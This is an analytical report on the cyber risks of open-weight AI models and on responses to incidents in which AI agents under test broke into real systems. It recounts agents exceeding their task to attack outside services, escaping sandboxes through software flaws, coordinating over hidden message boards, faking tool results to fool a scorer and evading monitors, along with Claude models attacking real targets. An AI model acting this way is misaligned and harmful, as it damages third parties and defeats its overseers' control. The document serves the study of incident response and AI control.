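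In August 2026, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Users would want this fault corrected, so a company that uses K3 for programming has good reason to switch to a version that stays inside its sandbox. The company should still repair the sandbox, because existing copies of K3 will keep the fault.

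### What each party can still do

When a fault endangers the model's own users, the developer should publish a corrected version quickly and warn the companies that build on the model. The warning reaches people who follow the developer's announcements or download the model again. A warning about a dangerous capability needs more care, because attackers would learn which version to keep from a detailed comparison of the two.

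Licence terms can give a developer a little control over a model after its weights are released. Metro Libre reports that a company selling K3.1 Pro as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it takes in more than $20 million a year. Moonshot could use those agreements to require its largest resellers to install corrections, but this would not affect an attacker with a private copy.

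A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delist the model within minutes, which stops new downloads from that page. Existing copies keep working, and their holders can upload them elsewhere. Delisting is most useful in the first hours after a release, or for a modified version that few people have copied. For a famous model, it mainly keeps casual users away.

Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, because few people can run them at home. The files for K3.1 Pro take up about 5.6 terabytes, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and the model is practically impossible to run on a single machine with consumer graphics cards, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Most users will therefore pay a company to run the model for them, and that company can add classifiers, check identities and move every customer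 to a corrected version.

These measures miss a customer who rents bare machines and loads the weights onto them. A provider normally doesn't inspect what its customers compute, and if it cuts one off after a complaint, the customer can move to another provider. The hardware barrier is also temporary. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

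Defenders can protect against every copy of the model, altered or not, by repairing the systems it could attack. With a hosted model, the finder gives the developer a day or two before contacting CISA or its national equivalent. With an open-weight model, the finder should contact both at about the same time, because the developer's correction won't reach the copies attackers already have. The finder can also publish the general finding sooner, although each unpatched software flaw still has its own embargo.

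### How much time defenders have

The most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. If a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw, defenders can use it to search their own systems before an open-weight model gains the same ability.

The length of the delay depends on what testers measure. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have private questions.

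| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out in November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI | Cyber skill, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skill, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

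Private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to public questions. The last two rows are the most relevant to attacks on computers. The low end of AISI's range comes from short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four months. The high end comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, on which it trailed by nearly seven months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

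The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so defenders seem to have less time now. Epoch AI's figure is a little longer than AISI's, but it covers GLM-5.3 and predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. K3.1 Pro beats GLM-5.3 on all three cyber tests in the results that IT之家 reproduces.

It would be prudent to plan on a lag of four months between closed and open models. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen. A lag of four to seven months would bring open models to that level between August and November, although AISI warns that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. Progress can also be abrupt. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that, as recently as the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on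 CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks.

The delay helps only those who can use a closed model in the meantime. American organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks in June missed more than a tenth of a four-month window. Once an open model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make more than 40 attempts with the open model for the price of one with the closed model.

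### Testing before release

Few mitigations work after a model's weights are released, so developers have to do most of the work beforehand. A developer should test both the model it plans to publish and the version an attacker could make from it. In a sealed environment, staff remove the refusals from a private copy, train it further on the dangerous subject, give it good tools and then measure what it can do.

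The result depends on how much effort staff put into retraining the model. If they spend a few hundred dollars and the model stays weak, they have learned little about what an attacker with a million dollars could do. The developer also needs to leave a safety margin, because people will later use better tools and training methods on the released model.

If a developer offers a model as a hosted service before publishing its weights, outsiders have a chance to test it, and the developer can still hold the weights back if a tester finds something alarming. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared between those dates, on 23 July.

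The two government bodies tested K3 on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to write exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never got its own code to run on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

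These facts were useful before the release, but eleven days left Moonshot little time to act on them. The testers could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Outsiders also can't normally retrain a hosted model to see what an attacker might make of it. Lending a few trusted testers a private copy of the weights for a month or two would help with both problems. In the United States, official testing may miss open models entirely, because the White House's voluntary scheme doesn't cover them so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

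### Filtering the training data

An attacker who removes a model's safeguards cannot recover dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this idea by training several versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one version on all the text. For the others, a program searched the text for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats.

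The strictest filter dropped every suspicious document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In the final phase, a milder filter passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, which kept the harmless biology documents. That filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with harmless questions on closely related biology. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading. On the original set of questions, a model could score 46% just by picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare the choices. The filtered models scored about the same as chance on the second test, and their general knowledge didn't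 suffer.

The researchers then tampered with the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted this substantially. Tamper-resistant training, which developers apply to a finished model, had done much worse in earlier research, where attackers could consistently undo it within several hundred steps. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of harmful text. In *Deep Ignorance*, it quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia articles, so an honest user could disable it by accident.

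This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive in released weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a well-funded group could afford far more. The model was also small. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights, and a larger model may be better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

Filtering also had a clearer weakness, which was that the filtered models answered well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods together were stronger than either alone. But no version withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. Adding false information about biological threats to the training text brought no convincing improvement over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

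### Why hacking is harder to filter out

The biology filter worked on facts that appear in a small share of documents, many of which use distinctive vocabulary. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, so a word filter strict enough to remove everything useful for attacks would also remove much of what a programming assistant needs, including explanations of how to avoid security flaws.

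In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. A model used for hacking also usually has access to the relevant information, such as the target's source code and documentation. Filtering could still remove specialised knowledge, such as known ways around a particular defence. This would slow an attack that depends on that knowledge, but a capable model might rediscover the method by experiment.

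### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a model near the frontier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced this ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks the model practised. It removed both from the training of the version meant for release and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

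For comparison, it also trained a version without the removal. Both versions were evaluated on Moonshot's own test, which is based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to get code of its choice to run on the target.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
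| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

Developers seldom publish comparisons like this. The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. The rest of the improvement presumably came from programming practice that Moonshot wanted to keep, as one would expect given the overlap between hacking and programming.

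An attacker may also be able to make up the difference by trying again. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean a 43% chance of success per attempt. A fourth attempt would raise the total to 89%, close to the unfiltered version's score. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so an extra attempt would probably help less than this.

The test covers known flaws and gives a hint, so it is weak evidence of how well K3.1 Pro finds zero-days. Neither score shows what would happen if somebody trained the released model on the missing material. Lost capabilities may be easier to restore in K3.1 Pro than in the models in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot built it on K3 instead of training a new model from scratch on filtered text.

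Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with closed models. It aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, in the words quoted by The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and it reports that the model remains behind closed ones that had been public for at least three months. On ExploitBench, its results give K3.1 Pro 74.7%, Fable 5.1 83% and GPT-6 Astra 100%. (K3's score of 32% came from other testers, so the jump from K3 is only a rough guide.)

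Closed models are a poor baseline for judging misuse, however, because an attacker has to get past classifiers and identity checks to use the models' full capabilities. The models attackers could already download are a more relevant baseline. This comparison supports Moonshot's case, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored higher on Moonshot's own test. It also means that one developer's restraint achieves little if attackers can choose the strongest open model.

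Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro as a hosted model since 23 October. It published the weights on 4 November and could not take back the remaining 81% after that.

### The argument over openness

People who favour open weights also cite security. An organisation can run an open model on its own machines without sending confidential code to another company, and no developer or government can cut off its access, which happened to users of Fable 5. Researchers can inspect the weights and do safety work that a hosted model doesn't allow. Moonshot adds that open models help organisations check old software that seldom gets a security review.

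Hugging Face, for example, recently used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, considers this overstated. He thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

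This disagreement is mainly about how quickly defenders can act. Attackers and defenders get a new open model on the same day, but defenders also have to find the flaws, test the patches and install them without interrupting their work. Waiting a few months before publishing the weights therefore greatly helps defenders who patch slowly. It does little harm to those who patch quickly if they can use a closed model in the meantime, but some can't, because their data must stay in-house or nobody will give them access.

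Developers have the strongest reason to delay releasing a model's weights when the model is clearly better at attacking computers than every other open model. They should then wait until defenders have had several months with a closed model of similar skill. If attackers can already download an equally good model, waiting mainly deprives defenders. Moonshot's rule instead uses the most capable closed models as its limit, which would allow a large jump in what attackers can download.

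Another option is to release narrower models. Cisco, for example, has released open-weight models called Antares that look for vulnerabilities in code. A model built only to find flaws still helps an attacker, but less than one that can also write the exploit and carry out the attack.

### Stolen weights

Keeping weights closed helps only as long as nobody steals them. A theft gives defenders none of the time they rely on to prepare before a model's capabilities become more widely available. The developer may never have filtered the model or tested it after retraining, because it didn't expect to lose control of the weights. If the thief keeps the copy private, fewer people will have it than if it were publicly downloadable, but defenders may not know it exists. A developer that discovers a theft should immediately tell the government and the operators of essential services what the model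 can do, even if it doesn't yet know who took it.

The size of the files gives some protection against theft. Copying K3.1 Pro, which is 5.6 terabytes, takes more than 12 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of interrupting a theft of that size.

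## Responding when a model has broken into a real system

Once a model is inside someone else's computers, stopping it takes priority over grading the finding or agreeing on an embargo. The developer then has to preserve the evidence, tell the victims and the makers of any flawed software, secure the weights, investigate, and publish what it learns. OpenAI had to do all this in July 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face.

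OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working exploit. It had switched off the classifiers to measure the models' full ability. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it could reach Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply software packages. Copies of the models, each working as a separate agent, tried to cheat on the benchmark. They got online through flaws in Artifactory, which they also used to leave each other messages, and then entered Hugging Face's systems with the help of login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet.

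The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training get online through Artifactory, and an OpenAI team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads on-call staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| 5–6 July | After Artifactory crashes, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of it, rebuilds it and reports a flaw to JFrog |
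| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get online again by a different route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
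| 23 July | OpenAI has locked down the research model's weights |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

### The missed warnings

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent scanning the research network, and the on-call staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to pass messages and to reach other machines, but they advised that there was no need to stop the run.

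The staff may have expected to see hacking because they were running a hacking test. In such a test, where the activity takes place is a better guide to whether something has gone wrong than the type of activity. If an agent contacts a machine that isn't on its list of targets, staff should stop the run, whatever the task was.

The warnings also didn't reach the right people. The leaders who handled the Artifactory crash in July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although in late May another team had seen agents leaving messages and getting online. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. A shared record of odd model behaviour, which responders must search whenever they open an incident, would be an easy way to connect such observations.

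### Why patching one flaw did not contain the models

OpenAI's work on 5 and 6 July would have been a good response to an ordinary software flaw. Staff took Artifactory offline, kept a copy of its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights, and told JFrog about it. But 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, an agent reached the internet through it.

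The models could still find other routes after the patch closed the first one. On 9 July an agent exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory, and on 13 July agents used yet another to take control of the service again. On 19 July they adapted a published exploit for the Linux operating system to break out of Artifactory into the machine running it.

The agents also still had a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they worked.

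The scale of the tests made an escape more likely too. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If only one run in 10,000 found a way out, the chance of at least one escape in 20,000 independent runs would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. An agent that found a route could also post it for the others, so the runs weren't independent.

On 19 July a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra but with different post-training, found key material and code that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the first model would therefore not have been enough to contain the breach.

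After finding the agents' administrator account on 5 July, OpenAI should have kept the tests paused until the sandbox no longer depended on a service with internet access. For example, it could have loaded the necessary packages before each run and then cut the connection. This would have been less convenient, and some tasks would have failed because a package was missing. OpenAI removed Artifactory from this environment only after the break-in.

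Similarly, Hugging Face's repairs ended only the attack on Hugging Face, and agents kept attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

### Stopping the agents

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them, and took full control of a machine in the research network. That delay is far too long when the intruder is a large group of agents that share their discoveries, though it might be tolerable with a slow human intruder.

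Responders had to do more than stop the runs. In the first hours of 20 July, they shut down six workloads that the models had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also blocked the evaluation from restarting and, at first, denied this kind of research workload all outbound network access.

Responders should normally cut the network connection first, because this contains agents they haven't found yet. They can then stop the runs and remove accounts. They have to cut the connection from outside the environment, since agents with administrator rights may be able to restore it. OpenAI is building tools that let staff halt every run of a particular evaluation or type of agent at once.

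### Keeping evidence that the model could have altered

Before deleting the files the agents had stored on an outside service, OpenAI kept a copy. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in those files, which led them to connect the two investigations. If they had simply deleted the files, they would probably have taken longer to make the connection.

The agents had also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked tool results. In one transcript, a command that should have printed one word is followed by a different word. The cases they found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning suggests that the agents wanted to fool the benchmark's automated scorer, not people.

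OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked results in the investigators' transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record. Agents could also have changed the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed much of the board, but they can't rule it out.

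A developer should send logs continuously during a run to a machine that the model's commands cannot reach, and that machine should be able to add entries but not change old ones. Investigators can check the transcripts against network records from a separate firewall.

The victim needs evidence too, and may have trouble analysing it. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading hosted models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI's cyber classifiers later hindered the outside investigators as well, until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the classifiers.

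Organisations that might need to analyse an attack should arrange access to a suitable model in advance, either through a verification programme or by running an open-weight model themselves.

### Telling victims and software makers

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, closed the holes, replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. On 17 July, the day after the attack became public, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. According to Willison (2026) in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

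The attack on Hugging Face could have been linked to its source sooner. Hugging Face's post of 16 July described an autonomous agent that seemed to use software built for security research. Any company running cyber tests at the time could have searched its outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's addresses that day. Developers should check their traffic this way whenever a victim reports an attack by unidentified AI agents, because their own models may be responsible.

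In an update to its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it was notifying the services' owners. The account holders need to know as well, since they may be harmed even if the service is not. For example, agents took over an application that a customer ran on Modal, a cloud computing company, without compromising Modal's own platform.

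A notice to a victim should list every credential and file the model obtained and everywhere it put copies. In this case agents had moved some of Hugging Face's private data through public repositories, so other people could have downloaded it, and deleting OpenAI's copy would not have removed theirs.

The developer should warn the victim without waiting for a complete investigation or for lawyers to settle whether a report is compulsory. A short warning lets the victim start protecting itself, and the developer can send corrections later.

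OpenAI told JFrog about the first Artifactory flaw on 6 July and reported others after the break-in. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says the company released a fix for all customers. JFrog could protect its cloud customers directly, but those who ran Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to install the new version. When a model has used an unknown flaw in a real attack, the model's developer should tell the software's maker on the day it identifies the flaw, because many of the maker's other customers may be exposed to it.

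### Locking down the weights

A model that has broken out is also dangerous in storage, because another team may restart it without knowing what happened. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known workloads using models in the research model's family and restricted access to the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training).

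OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Changing keys is a sensible precaution when agents have had access to stored secrets. But finding the last checkpoint took nine days from the link with Hugging Face. A developer can shorten this search by keeping a list of every checkpoint, the people and programs that can run it, and the models trained from it.

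GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to the public, although it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said this was because the public version runs with safeguards that were absent from the tests. In a later OpenAI evaluation, ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI measured this reduction only on ExploitGym.

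Claude Fable 5 went offline over a jailbreak, while GPT-5.6 Sol stayed online after taking part in a real break-in. The difference makes some sense because the jailbreak exposed a gap in safeguards that the public relied on. The break-in showed what a model could do without its safeguards, so the most urgent repairs were to OpenAI's test environment.

### What OpenAI published, and when

OpenAI publicly disclosed its models' role in the breach within a day or so of making the connection. In its notice of 21 July, it identified the models and said they had escaped through an unknown flaw, but it didn't mention the warnings in May and June. Three days later, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face said he saw no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But ITPro's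 *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also called for "radical transparency".

OpenAI presented a reconstruction at the Black Hat security conference in early August and published the technical report three weeks later. The report is unusually detailed and includes facts that embarrass the company, such as the decision of 27 June.

Publishing early left some of the first account incomplete. OpenAI initially said the models wanted the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many already had the answers the scorer would accept, but they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores.

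The early notice was still worthwhile, because it prompted another developer to look for similar cases.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Two days after OpenAI's notice, Anthropic began reviewing its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

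The cause was much simpler than at OpenAI. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about internet access. The machines were online, but Anthropic had told Claude that they weren't, so Claude at first treated real systems as part of a simulation.

The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason.
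- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had noted that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

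The earliest incident dates from April, so Anthropic took about three months to notice it. It stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review, Thursday 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified the organisations on Monday. The two it reached had detected nothing, and by 30 July it was still trying to contact the third.

Waiting over the weekend to notify the victim is hard to justify when stolen credentials might still work. A victim that hears about an attack three months later may have deleted its own logs, which makes the developer's evidence more important.

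These cases show why a developer can't rely on spot checks after the tests. With six bad runs among 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of them. An automatic alarm for any connection to an outside address would be much more reliable, and nobody would have to interpret what the model was trying to do.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That fairly describes how Claude got online. But closing the connection doesn't change Opus 4.7's willingness to continue after recognising a real target, or how far Mythos 5 went. Anthropic says it will focus more training on the second problem. It also thinks that clear instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents. Such instructions would be worth adding, but OpenAI's agents looked for ways around clear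 instructions to use only the specified flaw.

Anthropic later paused some training, tightened security and made organisational changes, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Other organisations have reported similar behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests, which Wijk and colleagues cite when they state that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Meta was one of four developers that gave non-public information to METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026. That report documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping sandboxes. In an initial scan of its own evaluations, METR (2026) found no evidence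 of agents hacking outsiders.

### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract with METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

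The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI added a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

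They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before taking part, many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task. A monitor that read the reasoning could have used these explicit statements to help detect the attack.

The investigation has serious limits. It concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The two sides had agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it does not independently check the decision to let the run of 27 June continue.

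OpenAI could also remove any non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They admit that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their findings.

Another weakness is that the investigators had to give most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it lied, but aren't confident that they would have noticed. Having a different company's model repeat part of the analysis would be a useful check.

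### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Before this work began, METR had proposed a more thorough inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst ones. These investigations would examine what the model did and which parts of its training produced the behaviour.

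| METR's proposal | The OpenAI investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol; OpenAI had locked the main model away |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Out of scope |

OpenAI examined the training and found that some runs had rewarded agents for cheating and for probing the systems around them, and that such behaviour became more common as training went on. This is a plausible explanation of the attack. A proper test would be to train a model without the suspect tasks and check whether the behaviour disappears. METR suggests such experiments for the most thorough investigations.

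METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. This makes sense, because other developers need to know quickly how a model got out, while the study of its training can wait. The main obstacle is that the company decides whom to invite and what they may ask. Developers could reduce this problem by agreeing on the scope and the rules for redaction before an incident.

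Locking the model down also makes it harder to investigate, because investigators need to run it. OpenAI said even its own researchers could no longer use the main model. A compromise would be to keep one copy on machines with no outside connection and let investigators run it there under supervision.

### OpenAI's new rules and their weaknesses

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success, on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and that new controls increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold.

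The new rules require automated monitoring of a model's reasoning when it is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol and uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. For models in Astra's class, the rules also require monitoring during all other tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page security and research staff at any hour. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes of the page that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

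The new rule reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, staff asked whether the activity was bad enough to justify stopping the run. If the system had classed the alert as severe, the rule would have required them to pause the run, because they already knew the alert was genuine. The rule would also have helped on 19 July, when agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

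But if staff take the full 30 minutes to decide, an agent could finish stealing credentials before they act. On 11 July, 29 minutes passed between an agent uploading a malicious file to Hugging Face and Hugging Face's production credentials appearing on the message board. For a clear breach, such as a connection from a sealed sandbox to an unknown address, the system should cut the connection automatically and let staff investigate afterwards. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

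OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after seeing the incident, and the next one may look different. The monitoring also depends on the model writing down its intentions, as these agents did, and Astra has sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors in tests. The new network controls are therefore at least as important as the monitoring. They put risky workloads behind two separate layers of isolation, so breaking through one shouldn't be enough to get online.

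OpenAI plans to clarify who decides when to notify affected parties, but its plan sets no time limit for notifying them. Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and they could reasonably be given another hour to warn the owner of any outside system the model has reached.

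## Legal deadlines for reporting incidents

The AI safety laws of California, New York and the EU require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, but set no deadline for telling the victim. A separate EU law covers the makers of flawed software. Almost all of these duties begin only after something has gone wrong.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
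|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Access to or theft of weights, or "loss of control", that causes death or bodily injury; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
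| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
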